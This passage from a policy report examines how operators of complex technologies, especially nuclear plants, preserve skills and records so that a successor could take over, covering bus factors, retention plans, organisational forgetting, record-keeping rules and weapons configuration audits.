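Adding a second person who has a skill reduces the risk of losing it the most. A third reduces that risk to about 1%, even in a year like NASA's. But if an operator depends on 100 skills, each with its own three holders, the chance of completely losing at least one in such a year is about two in three. The protection lasts only if somebody starts training a new person as soon as a holder leaves, as the last column shows.

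An overseer can check a count of the people who can do a task more easily than a position factor, because the overseer can ask for their names and watch them do it. The mandate would have to define who counts. "Has done the task without help in the past year" is much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than "has received training".

The calculation is too optimistic when people leave for the same reason. Suppose the 22% is an average over two sites of equal size, one where 4% of the staff leave and another, which is closing, where 40% leave. If the three people who hold a skill all work at the same site, the chance of losing all three is almost zero at the first site and 6.4% at the second. The average is 3.2%, three times the figure in the table, although the overall departure rate is still 22%.

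Common causes of this kind often occur in the nuclear industry. Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009) describe German nuclear staff looking for work in other industries after the government decided to phase out nuclear power. The operator of China's Daya Bay plant expected to lose experienced people because its owners were moving them to new plants. The TVA offered retirement incentives to many employees at once. Even without such events, people who joined in the same hiring wave will reach retirement at about the same time. Knowledge is therefore safer with three holders of different ages at different sites than with three who trained together and share an office.

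In the extreme case, the operator is dismissed. If all its staff go with it, a skill that ten of them share is as exposed as a skill that only one of them has. The IAEA's scores don't measure this risk, because the position factor is lower when a colleague shares the knowledge, which assumes the colleague will stay. If the aim is to keep a successor operator ready, the mandate should require a separate count of the people outside the incumbent who have each skill. Some may work for contractors. Palo Verde already scores its key contractors, and Koeberg applies its standard to outside suppliers.

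### The bus factor in software

Software developers have their own version of this count, called the bus factor or truck factor. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest number of engineers who would have to leave for a project to stall. The name comes from imagining that a bus hits them.

Researchers usually estimate a project's bus factor from the record of who changed which file. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes the best-known algorithm, which first identifies the experts on each file from their share in writing it. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no expert left. The bus factor is the number of developers removed. Suppose a project has ten files with one expert each: Ana for five, Ben for three and Chen for two.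 Removing Ana leaves exactly half the files without an expert, and removing Ben as well brings that to eight files, so the bus factor is 2.

Measured bus factors are low. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which introduced the algorithm, found a value of 2 or less in 65% of the systems it examined. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects with a cruder measure, the number of developers who together made half of all changes. At first, 90% of projects appeared to depend on a single developer. Merging duplicate identities, such as one person's two email addresses, raised that figure to 96% and reduced the number of projects with a bus factor of at least 2 from 18.7 million to 6.7 million.

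Most of those 190 million are presumably small personal projects, so the 96% is weak evidence about software that many people rely on. The size of the correction matters more to someone drafting a requirement. A clause requiring "a bus factor of at least three" would be nearly meaningless unless it also specified the formula and how to identify people, because an operator could otherwise choose whichever version gave the better result.

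A low value is a warning, though not a certain one. *MALTA* (2026) describes it as a significant predictor that developers will abandon a project. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) cites a study of 1,932 open-source projects in which 16% had lost all their key engineers, and other engineers continued the work in 41% of those cases. But anyone can read an open-source project's code and start working on it. The successor to a nuclear operator, or to a company that keeps its AI systems secret, would not have that advantage.

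The estimates also miss much of what people know. When the 2016 study asked developers about their own systems, 84% of the valid answers agreed at least partly that it had named the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the bus factor itself. A record of changes does not show who learned the code by reviewing it or talking about it, or whether an author still remembers a file from years ago. *Bus Factor In Practice* suggests adding data on reviews and conversations.

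AI-written code adds a problem that the 2025 study was designed to investigate. The algorithm counts anyone who submits code as understanding it. If an AI system wrote the code, that person may understand very little of it, so a project could have a high bus factor and no human expert. An operator whose staff work this way would have to show that the people it counts can explain and repair the code themselves.

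## How to pass on skills and keep them in use

Once managers know who has rare knowledge, they have to get that person to pass it on before leaving. The nuclear industry usually does this with retention plans, most of which end when the learner finishes training. But skills can fade without practice, so an operator that trains a successor also has to give them something to practise on.

### Writing a retention plan

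The IAEA reprints a plan that the Sequoyah plant drew up in November 2004 for its expert in pipe-analysis software, the engineer whose total score was 20. The expert's supervisor wrote the plan, and the expert and the site vice president reviewed it. These were the main steps:

| Step | Who does it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a replacement | Deputy supervisor | December 2004 |
| Assemble a library of handbooks, procedures and criteria | The expert, with the replacement | July 2005 |
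| Take an outside course on piping analysis | The replacement | September 2005 |
| Complete the plant's qualification, with the supervisor as mentor | The replacement | September 2005 |
| Work on trial tasks under the expert's direction | Supervisor and expert | Ongoing |

The supervisor estimated that a graduate engineer could become proficient in about six months, but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. A replacement chosen in December 2004 would therefore reach the higher standard around the end of 2006, after managers expected the expert to leave. Even if everyone had met every deadline, the plant could have gone some months without a fully trained person to call in an emergency. Sequoyah had some cover, because a colleague was training as a backup and two engineers at head office had used the software before. It would have been safer to decide which standard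 the replacement had to reach, then count back from the departure date to set the start of training.

Supervisors cannot list knowledge that only the expert has, so many plans begin with an interview by a trained questioner. The IAEA publishes a set of questions for these interviews. The early ones are broad, such as what the expert would tell a replacement if they had only one day, and what they learned the hard way but wish someone had taught them.

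Later questions cover tasks, facts and patterns. The questions about facts include where the spare parts are and whom to call for a quick decision or repair. The questions about patterns, which come closest to tacit knowledge, include which signs predict a major failure and which sounds or readings seem alarming but are routine. The foreman at the waterworks could answer the last of these for his river, but a newcomer who read his answer would still need practice at applying it.

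The interviewer first lists the expert's skills, skipping any that everyone with the same qualification would have, and leaves detailed instructions for later. Some questions overlap to catch things the expert forgot the first time. For each item, the expert says whether anyone has written it down, who else knows it, how long it takes to learn and what would happen if nobody knew it. The manager can then decide what to pass on first. At the South Ukraine nuclear plant a psychologist led the interviews, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, also put psychologists on its interview teams.

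A cheaper method is to give departing employees a form to fill in. The IAEA warns that some steps become so ingrained that experts no longer recognise them as critical. An interviewer can ask how the expert knew to do something, but a form doesn't allow follow-up questions. If the employee has died or been dismissed, the supervisor fills in the form instead, and may know very little of the information it requires.

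### Choosing a method and checking the result

The IAEA lists 19 methods for capturing, passing on and storing knowledge. The table groups some of them by the knowledge they suit best.

| Knowledge | Suitable methods | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and facts | Written procedures, desk guides, databases | Somebody has to keep them up to date |
| Physical technique | Video, simulators, apprenticeship | Video alone gives the learner no feedback |
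| Judgement in unusual cases | Mentoring, shadowing, overlap in post | These are slow and leave no record |

Because mentoring leaves no record, the IAEA suggests combining it with a method that produces one. Overlap, in which the expert and the replacement both hold the post for a time, costs more than the other methods because the employer pays two people for one job. But the IAEA estimates that replacing a key expert may cost one or two years' salary anyway, so a few months of overlap may be cheap by comparison if it prevents a bad handover.

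Managers can also reduce the need for the knowledge. The IAEA's options include updating the equipment, simplifying the process and ending the task. If Sequoyah had moved to a common pipe-analysis package, it could have hired people who already knew how to use it, though replacing software used for safety calculations has drawbacks too.

The last step should be to check that the learner can do the work alone, and the IAEA's guidance is weakest here. It suggests counting interviews, reports, training plans and visits to the knowledge database, and its example of a success target is completing more than 80% of retention plans. A manager could meet that target even if the learners still could not do the job. Sequoyah's plan was better in this respect, because the replacement had to complete a qualification.

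A stronger check is to have the learner solve a past problem with a known answer, then a new one, without the expert present. Someone other than the expert or the learner's manager should judge the result, since both have an interest in declaring the handover finished. If a mandate requires retention plans, this check is the part most worth specifying.

### Why experts withhold knowledge

None of this works if the expert doesn't want to help. According to the IAEA, some experts regard what they know as their personal property. Others fear losing their status or job, feel cut off from the company, or think they know nothing worth sharing. Atomenergomash, the Rosatom division that makes power station equipment, reported that its experts had little motivation to prepare their replacements. This reluctance can be rational, since an engineer who has trained a replacement is easier to dismiss.

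The reasons experts give for sharing their knowledge include pride in being recognised, obligation to those who taught them, and seeing it as part of the job. Employers have tried to strengthen these motives. The Czech company ČEZ offered language lessons, trips to foreign conferences, an annual prize for the best written report of an expert's experience, certificates from a top manager, dinners and bonuses. Atomenergomash offered a special pension scheme and the chance to develop training courses. When choosing experts for its programme, it also considered candidates' motivation and their teaching skill, which they rated themselves. The Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria decided that it needed no extra incentives because its staff already shared their knowledge willingly.

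ČEZ says its rewards had a positive effect, but the IAEA's account gives no figures, so we can't tell which of them worked, if any. Certificates and prizes may help an expert who worries about status, but they do much less for one who expects to lose their job. An employer could guarantee that person's pay until the handover ends, and pay part of any bonus only when the learner passes an independent test.

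Internal rewards for passing on skills work poorly when the whole operator may be dismissed, because the managers who would give them also benefit from being hard to replace. A mandate would need to require the training while the operator and overseer are still on good terms, and give the overseer its own way to confirm that it happened.

### Results at Palo Verde and Kozloduy

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona began its programme after a period of poor performance and attention from regulators, which it attributed to lost knowledge. Managers repeat the assessment each year and review progress on the resulting plans every quarter.

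After its early rise, the number of high-risk employees fell from 36 in 2010 to 20 in 2013, while the number at medium risk rose from 37 to 45. Successful plans could produce this pattern, because an expert's knowledge stops being unique once a colleague has learned it. But the high-risk group would also shrink if experts retired and took their knowledge with them, or if managers rated people more leniently. The published totals do not separate these possibilities.

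Palo Verde also received an "excellent" rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to evaluate its own plants. The rating is outside evidence that the plant was performing well, but it does not show that the knowledge programme was the reason, because a plant recovering from a bad period usually changes many things at once. Palo Verde says its employees recognised that the risk assessments and plans had helped, but the IAEA reports no measurement of how much.

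Kozloduy designed its own scoring system, which combines the chance that someone will leave, the demands of the post and the person's individual expertise. It assessed 225 employees in 16 departments and assigned measures for 58 of them. Five cases were urgent, nine needed action in the short term and 44 in the medium term. For the urgent cases, Kozloduy immediately nominated four successors, arranged one overlap in post and fully mapped one expert's knowledge.

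These figures cover only decisions, not how many successors took over, how long they needed or what mistakes they made. Staff from Kozloduy and Palo Verde contributed to the IAEA report, and the plants were chosen for it as examples of good practice, so an average programme may well achieve less.

The assessments did show where plants depend on individuals. Kozloduy's most exposed posts were in middle management, electrical and mechanical maintenance, radiation protection and non-destructive testing (checking components for hidden flaws without damaging them). South Ukraine found 30 key experts among about 1,275 people in three departments. It was less worried about control room staff, who had detailed procedures, systematic training and people in reserve. The technical departments supporting them had many specialists and lacked clear procedures. A successor that prepared only a control room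 team could therefore miss the people who are hardest to replace.

There is very little independent evidence that knowledge programmes improve safety or output, because none of the IAEA's case studies compares similar departments with and without one. The methods are plausible, and some plants that used them did well. A large operator could test them better by introducing retention plans in half of its departments first. It could then compare the two halves on how long people new to critical posts took to start working unaided, and how often they made serious errors.

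### Posts that take years to learn

A plan that trains one person to replace one expert fails if that person resigns. A succession pool reduces this risk by training a group of people for a type of post before anyone knows who will fill which vacancy. South Ukraine keeps reserves for highly qualified staff, and Rosatom gives a mentor to everyone in its pool of future leaders. Atomenergomash identified nearly 250 people with important knowledge and chose just over 100 successors, so either some successors had to learn from several experts or some experts had nobody to teach.

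The right size for a pool of trainees depends on how long the post takes to learn. If *v* posts fall vacant each year, training takes *T* years and a share *s* of trainees finish, the employer needs roughly *vT/s* people in training at any time. Suppose a plant has ten specialists who stay for ten years on average, so about one leaves each year. If training takes four years and two-thirds of trainees finish, the plant needs about six trainees. If training took one year, it would need one or two.

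This makes pools expensive for the posts that need them most. In the IAEA's sketch of a nuclear career, the early stage lasts one to four years, and another stage on the way to becoming an expert lasts four to ten. An operator under pressure to cut costs can save money immediately by shrinking the pool, and may not notice any harm for several years.

A pool sized for normal turnover also offers little protection against a sudden loss. Perhaps one or two of the six trainees in the example would be in their final year, too few to replace the ten specialists if they all left together. If a mandate provides for a full replacement, the pool has to be large enough for that event, and at least some of its members have to be outside the incumbent.

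Fully trained people who wait years for a vacancy may leave, or they may stay and get worse at the work because they never do it.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers have studied this kind of loss in factories and shipyards. Workers usually need fewer hours for each ship or aircraft as they build more of them. The traditional learning curve treats all past production as equally useful, however long ago it took place. The standard model of forgetting gives more weight to recent production:

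*K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)*

Here *K(t)* is the organisation's stock of experience in month *t*, *q(t)* is the number of units it makes that month, and *λ* is the share of earlier experience it keeps from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, the stock equals the total number of units the organisation has ever made. If *λ* is below 1, a unit made *n* months ago counts as only *λⁿ* of a unit made today.

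When production stops, *q* is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month. With *λ* = 0.95, the organisation keeps 54% of its experience after a year (0.95¹²) and 29% after two (0.95²⁴).

With steady production, the stock levels off at *K* = *q*/(1 − *λ*), where each month's new experience only replaces what fades. With *λ* = 0.95, that is 20 months' worth of output. The next table starts from this level and shows what happens if the organisation cuts production.

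| Production after the cut | Experience left after one year | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 29% | 0% |
| A quarter of the old rate | 66% | 47% | 25% |
| Half of the old rate | 77% | 65% | 50% |

In this model, a little practice slows the loss of experience but preserves only a little of it. However, the model describes how efficiently an organisation works, not whether it can do the work at all. Researchers infer the stock of experience from the hours each unit takes, so a shipyard that has "forgotten" half its experience still builds ships, but more slowly. A little practice could be worth much more than the table suggests when the danger is that the product will not work at all, as with Fogbank.

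### What shipyards and aircraft factories lost

The best-known estimates come from the American yards that built Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo ships of the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly and that total past output greatly overstated how much of it lasted. In a 2025 book quoted in the online essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the physicist César Hidalgo puts their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of that knowledge after a year.

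Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records in the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships that each yard built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will need more hours, which can look like forgetting. Thompson found much slower forgetting than the earlier work had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds of the knowledge after a year, but Thompson's own summary is the better guide.

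Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* provides a second test, using the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed made only 250, and its output swung between 4 and 42 a year, so its experience could easily fade. Benkard had data on the labour hours each aircraft took. They fell to 226,000 for the 112th, about a sixth of what the first had needed, then rose to a second peak with the 181st, in March 1980.

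The traditional learning curve fitted the first 112 aircraft well but could not explain the later rise. When Benkard changed the model to let experience fade, its squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9. In his preferred estimate, Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. He also estimated that doubling the stock of experience cut labour hours by 35% to 40%. At these rates, an aircraft built after a year's halt would need roughly 36% to 43% more hours than one built just before the halt.

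Lockheed could have lost skills without any individual worker forgetting anything. It laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also required it to fill vacancies from within where possible, so a single opening could move as many as ten workers into unfamiliar jobs. This suggests that an employer can slow the loss of skills by keeping its teams together.

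Experience also carried over only partly between versions of the aircraft. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and built it in the same plants as the older ones. Benkard estimated that about 70% of the production tasks overlapped. Practice on a similar system is therefore useful, but an overseer should not assume it fully prepares a successor for the real one.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler explanations fit at least as well as forgetting. Two of them had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner while working for its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Their model, described in Clement (2011), *Is forgetting a problem?*, included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand replacement parts from unfinished planes. The model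 tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including an increase that might otherwise have looked like forgetting. When the researchers applied it to the L-1011, forgetting also appeared to play a smaller role, although they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

They also examined strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that a short break did little damage. But most of the same workers come back after a strike, and the managers never leave, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a break is long enough for both groups to find other jobs.

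The very high early estimates of how fast experience is lost now look hard to defend. Lockheed may have lost about 4% of its experience a month, or much less if shortages caused most of the extra hours. A rate from this research would probably be wrong for another technology, so drafters should not copy one into a mandate. It makes more sense to test people after a period without practice and set the timetable from the results.

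Keeping the same staff may not be enough either. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used ambulance company records to separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of skills fading among those who stay, and found that fading skills were a sizeable part of organizational forgetting. Low turnover is therefore only partial reassurance, particularly where AI agents have taken over the work that kept experts in practice.

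### Practising without normal production

American weapons designers have a practical reason to worry about this, because they have not been able to see a complete design work since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. According to GAO, the laboratories rely instead on computer models, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In hydrodynamic experiments, they replace the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and apply enough shock and pressure to make it behave like a liquid. In subcritical experiments, they compress real plutonium with high explosives without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

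This work gives scientists regular practice at making predictions and checking them, but it covers only part of a designer's job. In the defence authorisation act for 2016, Congress told NNSA to continually exercise all the capabilities needed to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons, and to pass experience to younger staff. NNSA's five weapon modernisation programmes also give its staff real work with deadlines. Without test explosions, nobody can directly compare today's designers with those of the 1980s, so the evidence that these exercises preserve the whole skill is incomplete.

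Britain's Astute submarines show what can happen when design work pauses while production continues. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness was still building the previous class, the Vanguards, in the 1990s. But its designers had done most of their work on that class years earlier, and many had left by the time the government ordered the first Astutes in 1997. The new programme soon fell behind, and from 2003 the American company Electric Boat, which had continued to design nuclear submarines, sent experienced people to help. The first Astute joined the navy in 2010, more than four years late.

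Lost skill was only part of the problem. The yard was also learning to use new computer design tools, and the Ministry of Defence had handed its former responsibilities to the contractor. But the case suggests that building submarines had not kept the yard good at designing them. In the terms used for takeovers, practice at the second level did not preserve skill at the third. Britain was also fortunate that a close ally had a company with the right experience and was willing to share that experience. The operator of a technology that only one or two organisations understand might not find such help.

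An exercise should therefore cover each level of takeover that the mandate requires, and use the real system where that is safe. Exercises should also be frequent enough to pass skills on. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the Ise Shrine in Japan is rebuilt every 20 years, partly to pass building techniques to the next generation. At that interval, a carpenter who learns on one rebuilding can lead the next. The 30-year gap between new manufacturing facilities at Y-12 was probably too long for that. The gap between exercises should be shorter than the time it takes for the people who did the last one to leave, and shorter still if their skills fade in the meantime.

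## Records that the law requires operators to keep

Even well-practised staff need to know what is inside the plant and why it is there. Expert interviews and retention plans are mostly voluntary, but the law requires nuclear operators to keep many of their technical records. The United States has some of the most detailed rules.

### What an American reactor operator must write down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, requires each operator to run a quality assurance programme for equipment that matters to safety. The programme must meet 18 criteria, including design control, document control and record-keeping. Under the design control criterion, the operator must carry the design basis correctly into its drawings, specifications and procedures, and check later changes as strictly as the original design. Under the record-keeping criterion,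 it must keep evidence of the work itself, such as test results and the qualifications of the people who did it, and store that evidence so that others can find it.

The operator must also maintain a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it is safe. A company first files this report to get its licence. In November 1976 the NRC proposed making operators send in revised pages as their plants changed, and the duty has applied since 1980. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, allows at most 24 months between updates. Each update must cover the effects of every change to the plant or procedures that the report describes. If operators made a change without asking the NRC first, they must include the analysis showing why they thought they didn't need permission. A company officer certifies that the update is accurate.

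An update may leave out changes from the six months before the operator files it. A change made just after one cut-off date could therefore stay out of the report for up to 30 months. That delay is acceptable for a regulator's reference copy, but control room staff could not work from drawings that old.

Operators must keep required records until the NRC terminates the licence, unless a rule sets another period. They must protect the records against loss and tampering. Copies must show the original stamps, initials and signatures, so a successor can see who approved a drawing.

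These duties help a successor considerably, but Congress and the NRC designed them for supervising the current operator. For example, the safety analysis report summarises the design, but the calculations behind it may exist only in a manufacturer's files. A rule for spent fuel casks, *Safety analysis report updating* in the Code of Federal Regulations, comes closer to a succession duty. It requires a company that holds the certificate for a cask design to give its updated report to everyone who uses the cask. If the company closes for good, it must pass the report to the new certificate holder or to the NRC. A drafter could borrow both ideas, since a successor is safer if it already has a copy.

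### One modification, step by step

Operators keep their records accurate through configuration management, which keeps the requirements, the documents and the plant in agreement when any of them changes. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) describes a project that went wrong at an unnamed plant. The plant was replacing its motor control centres, the switchgear that runs emergency cooling equipment, with versions that could withstand stronger earthquakes. If normal power fails, this switchgear has to transfer the equipment to the emergency supply, which the old system did in 100 milliseconds.

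| Step | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find the requirements | Engineers list everything the old equipment has to do | The plant gave its design contractor no requirement for transfer time |
| Choose the equipment | Engineers check the new parts against each requirement | The manufacturer matched "form, fit, function", a standard suited to ordinary commercial equipment |
| Analyse and approve | Engineers work out the effect on connected systems before anyone approves the change | Nobody analysed the timing, and the plant approved the parts |
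| Install and test | Staff test the new equipment in place | The transfer took more than 140 milliseconds, and the equipment failed its start-up test |

If the equipment had passed, staff would next have updated the drawings, operating procedures, maintenance instructions and spare parts lists. An American operator would also have included the change in its next safety analysis report.

The test revealed the mistake only after installation had impaired an emergency system. The manufacturer could have supplied parts with the original timing as a special order, with extra cost and some delay. The plant also had records of earlier problems with transfer times, but nobody had used them to update the design requirements. The designers needed to know how fast the switchgear had to work, so even a perfect drawing of the old switchgear would not have prevented the failure.

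A plant can change without anyone ordering new equipment. At a site with several reactors, builders left a temporary bulkhead inside a duct that would carry steam away in an accident. Engineers had to show that the duct still had enough room and adjust the safety analysis to account for the bulkhead. Somebody working only from the original drawings would not have known it was there.

### Rebuilding a lost design basis

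When a plant's records have stopped matching the plant over the years, the operator may have to reconstruct the design basis. The operator of Sweden's Forsmark plant did this after a 1992 incident at another Swedish plant, Barsebäck. A valve there opened by mistake and blew insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris clogged strainers that fed the emergency cooling pumps. Forsmark's operator found similar weaknesses in its own safety analysis and worried that it might have missed others.

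The main project ran from 1995 to 1999. Forsmark's original designer wrote reports on what each safety function required and why, and plant staff checked them against the actual plant. It was hard to get enough time from specialists, who were also needed for maintenance shutdowns and modernisation. According to the IAEA, Forsmark's staff have only recently begun to use the results as intended.

Forsmark could still call on the designer, but at other plants the company that holds the missing calculations may refuse to sell them or may have closed. The IAEA reports that some operators abandoned reconstruction projects or cut them back drastically, and warns that attempts at a "complete" reconstruction will probably fail. It advises operators to limit the scope, for example to the systems that matter most to safety. A successor that inherits poor records would have to choose what to reconstruct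 while also learning to run the plant.

### Keeping people who understand the design

A nuclear plant usually outlasts the careers of the people who designed it. To address this, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety proposed a design authority in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003). The authority is a part of the operator's organisation that is responsible for understanding the design and approving changes to it. According to a presentation to INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, its duties under INSAG-19 include preserving and expanding knowledge of the design, and recovering that knowledge if it is lost.

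ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) says British inspectors expect a design authority to be independent of the people who operate the plant and to report to the company's board. It should be able to reject a design change and to recommend that the plant stop operating. At a minimum, it should know the research and assumptions behind the design and have "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". It should also be able to have the design calculations reproduced.

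Few operators can do all this alone, so they may contract specialists, whom ONR calls responsible designers, to look after parts of the design. The operator remains responsible overall and must know enough to judge the specialists' work. ONR expects the contracts to let the operator inspect the specialists' knowledge, and expects a plan in case a specialist firm goes bankrupt or is bought. Inside the operator, anyone who is the only expert on a subject should have a succession plan.

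A design authority can still make mistakes. The one at the plant with the slow switchgear approved the parts. An inspector should therefore examine some of the authority's decisions as well as its position on the organisation chart.

However, an overseer that dismisses the operator also loses the design authority. For Britain's submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, by contrast, a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence acts as design authority for several sites. If the ministry replaced the company running one site, the people who understood the design could stay in place. An AI trustee could consider a similar split, although the central body would then become the hardest organisation to replace.

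### Aviation ties the records to a certificate

In civil aviation, responsibility for the design also lies outside the operator. A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and its holder is usually the manufacturer rather than an airline. European rules require the holder to keep the relevant drawings, design information and test reports available to the regulator. The holder must also investigate failures and supply maintenance instructions. In the United States, the approved design includes information on materials and manufacturing processes as well as drawings.

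World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach* describes the World Nuclear Association's comparison of the aviation and nuclear industries. The association found that an aircraft's original designer always helps respond to safety problems, whereas reactor vendors have no continuing responsibility for their designs. It suggested that nuclear power would be safer and cheaper if the original designers stayed more involved. That is plausible, but the association's members include reactor vendors, who would be paid for the extra work.

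When a European type certificate is transferred, the new holder must show that it can carry out the old holder's duties. It could hardly do so without the design data, so the rule gives a buyer a strong reason to insist on getting the data. American rules require the holder to notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in writing before a transfer.

Congress also allows the FAA to release the engineering data it has on an abandoned design if the certificate has been inactive for three years, the agency cannot find the owner or the owner's heirs, and the release would improve safety. This can help someone keep an old aircraft flying, but only if the FAA has the data they need.

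The manufacturer holds the design records, so a country can replace a failing airline without losing them, but replacing the manufacturer would be much harder. The aviation system gives good support to a successor that only has to operate the technology, and much less to one that has to develop it further.

### Missing records for nuclear weapons

The US weapons complex has strict documentation rules, but its records have fallen short in other cases besides Fogbank. After several allegations, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Nuclear Weapons Systems Configuration Management* (2014) examined the records of weapons still in service.

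NNSA requires an "as-built definition" for every weapon, a list of the exact version of each drawing, specification and other document used to build it. The auditors looked for these lists, the drawings on them, and the reasons engineers had given for accepting parts that did not meet specifications.

| What the auditors looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| As-built definitions for 36 weapons, at the Pantex plant | 14 missing |
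| Complete drawings for the other 22 weapons | 13 weapons had at least one drawing missing |
| Drawings of neutron generators, a key weapon component, at Sandia National Laboratories | 16 of 36 missing |
| Reasons for accepting substandard parts, at Los Alamos | 19 of 30 missing |
| Reasons for accepting substandard parts, at Sandia | 7 of 46 missing |
| As-built definitions and drawings for plutonium cores, at Los Alamos | All 24 found |

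Only nine of the 36 weapons had a complete set. The auditors chose the weapons to cover as many different designs as possible, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of the stockpile had incomplete records. Weapons of the same type tended to have the same gaps. All three examples of one version of the B61 bomb had complete records, while all three examples of two other versions had no as-built definition. A record counted as missing if staff could not find it in the official systems. Sandia thought some of its drawings might be somewhere else, but a new operator would have even less idea where to look.

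Pantex staff tried rebuilding three of the missing definitions, which took only about 40 hours each, but the auditors could not confirm that the new versions matched the lost ones. They had already rejected one proposed method because it pointed to different drawings from those in the original definitions.

The perfect result for plutonium cores came after Los Alamos scanned the records and linked them to serial numbers. Staff estimated that finding the same 24 sets of records before 2012 would have taken about two years. Elsewhere, old film was decaying and X-ray images were sticking together. One investigation into a possible weapon defect stayed open for 12 years for lack of data. An internal report estimated that it would have taken less than three years with searchable records.

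The auditors also found that somebody at Los Alamos had altered an approved drawing without recording the change. Officials could not explain the alteration and "assumed" it was necessary. NNSA later said the change had corrected an error, which may well be true. But about 30 designers at Los Alamos could edit approved drawings, including those for weapons they did not work on, whereas approved drawings at Sandia were read-only.

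Los Alamos officials thought reviewers had accepted substandard parts without a written justification because they knew the engineers and trusted their opinion. Many forms recorded only that an engineer had judged that the defect did not affect "form, fit and function", which is adequate only until the engineer retires. Sandia had made the justification a compulsory field and trained staff to write one, and the auditors found no missing justifications there after 2010. A compulsory field is a simple remedy, but someone still has to read the justifications.

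The National Nuclear Security Administration had rules for keeping records, but auditors concluded that for decades neither the agency nor its sites had treated the original records as a priority, and that they collected information only when a project needed it. A duty to keep records therefore needs regular checks, including for equipment that nobody is currently working on.

### Taking apart a Saturn V engine

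Around 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket and last flew in 1973. NASA was considering kerosene-burning engines for its new Space Launch System.

3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* describes the surviving blueprints as incomplete and different from the engine as built. The team scanned the outside of an engine, took it apart and scanned the pieces to produce new computer drawings. The engine had more than 400 major parts, and the team worried about reassembling it correctly. 3D Systems sold the scanning technology the team used, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem, and it does not list what the drawings omitted.

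Even with accurate shapes, the engineers did not know enough about how the engine performed. They took the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, from an F-1 stored at Marshall, and obtained another from the Smithsonian museum. *Blast from the Past* reports a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013. According to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*, modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, in a digital form better suited to computer models. The staff also gained practice with kerosene, which a Marshall director said they had not tested with "in some time".

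About three years later, engineers 3D-printed a new gas generator and fired it on the same stand. According to the NASA account, the 2013 data let them compare the old part directly with the new one.

The project shows that a capable team can recover much lost design information, but this team had real engines to take apart, and it tested only one component rather than a complete new F-1. A successor with only the drawings would have had a much harder job. A duty to preserve records could therefore also require the operator to keep a working example of the equipment.

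### How to test a set of records

To test whether records are complete, an inspector should start with the equipment and look for its documents. Starting from the index would miss anything that nobody had recorded, such as the bypass pipe at the waterworks. The sample should be random and cover every type of equipment. If a share *p* of records is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no gaps is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With 10% missing, an inspector who looked for 30 records would have only a 4% chance of finding them all. Finding all 30 is therefore good evidence that less than 10% are missing, but for the most dangerous equipment the inspector should check everything.

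An inspector can test whether the records are current by comparing the drawings and procedures with recent repair orders and purchases. It is also useful to measure how long after each change the document was updated. A mandate could allow months for a summary report but require staff to correct operating procedures before the equipment goes back into service.

Someone who was not involved in a decision should check the recorded reasons for it. That person should be able to explain from the file why the engineers chose one option, what they rejected, and what new fact would change the decision. Exceptions to the rules are a good place to start, since engineers often settle them informally. If a file gave the switchgear's transfer time as 100 milliseconds but not what depended on it, a successor could not judge whether 140 milliseconds was dangerous.

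The hardest test is to give the records to competent engineers from another organisation and ask them to do a real task, such as reproducing a safety calculation or planning the replacement of an obsolete part. The engineers should first try it without help from the incumbent's staff and write down every question they cannot answer. The incumbent can answer some of those questions by adding a document, but others will need training or practice. The inspector should set a different task next time so that the incumbent can't prepare only for the first one.

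## How source-code escrow works and when it fails

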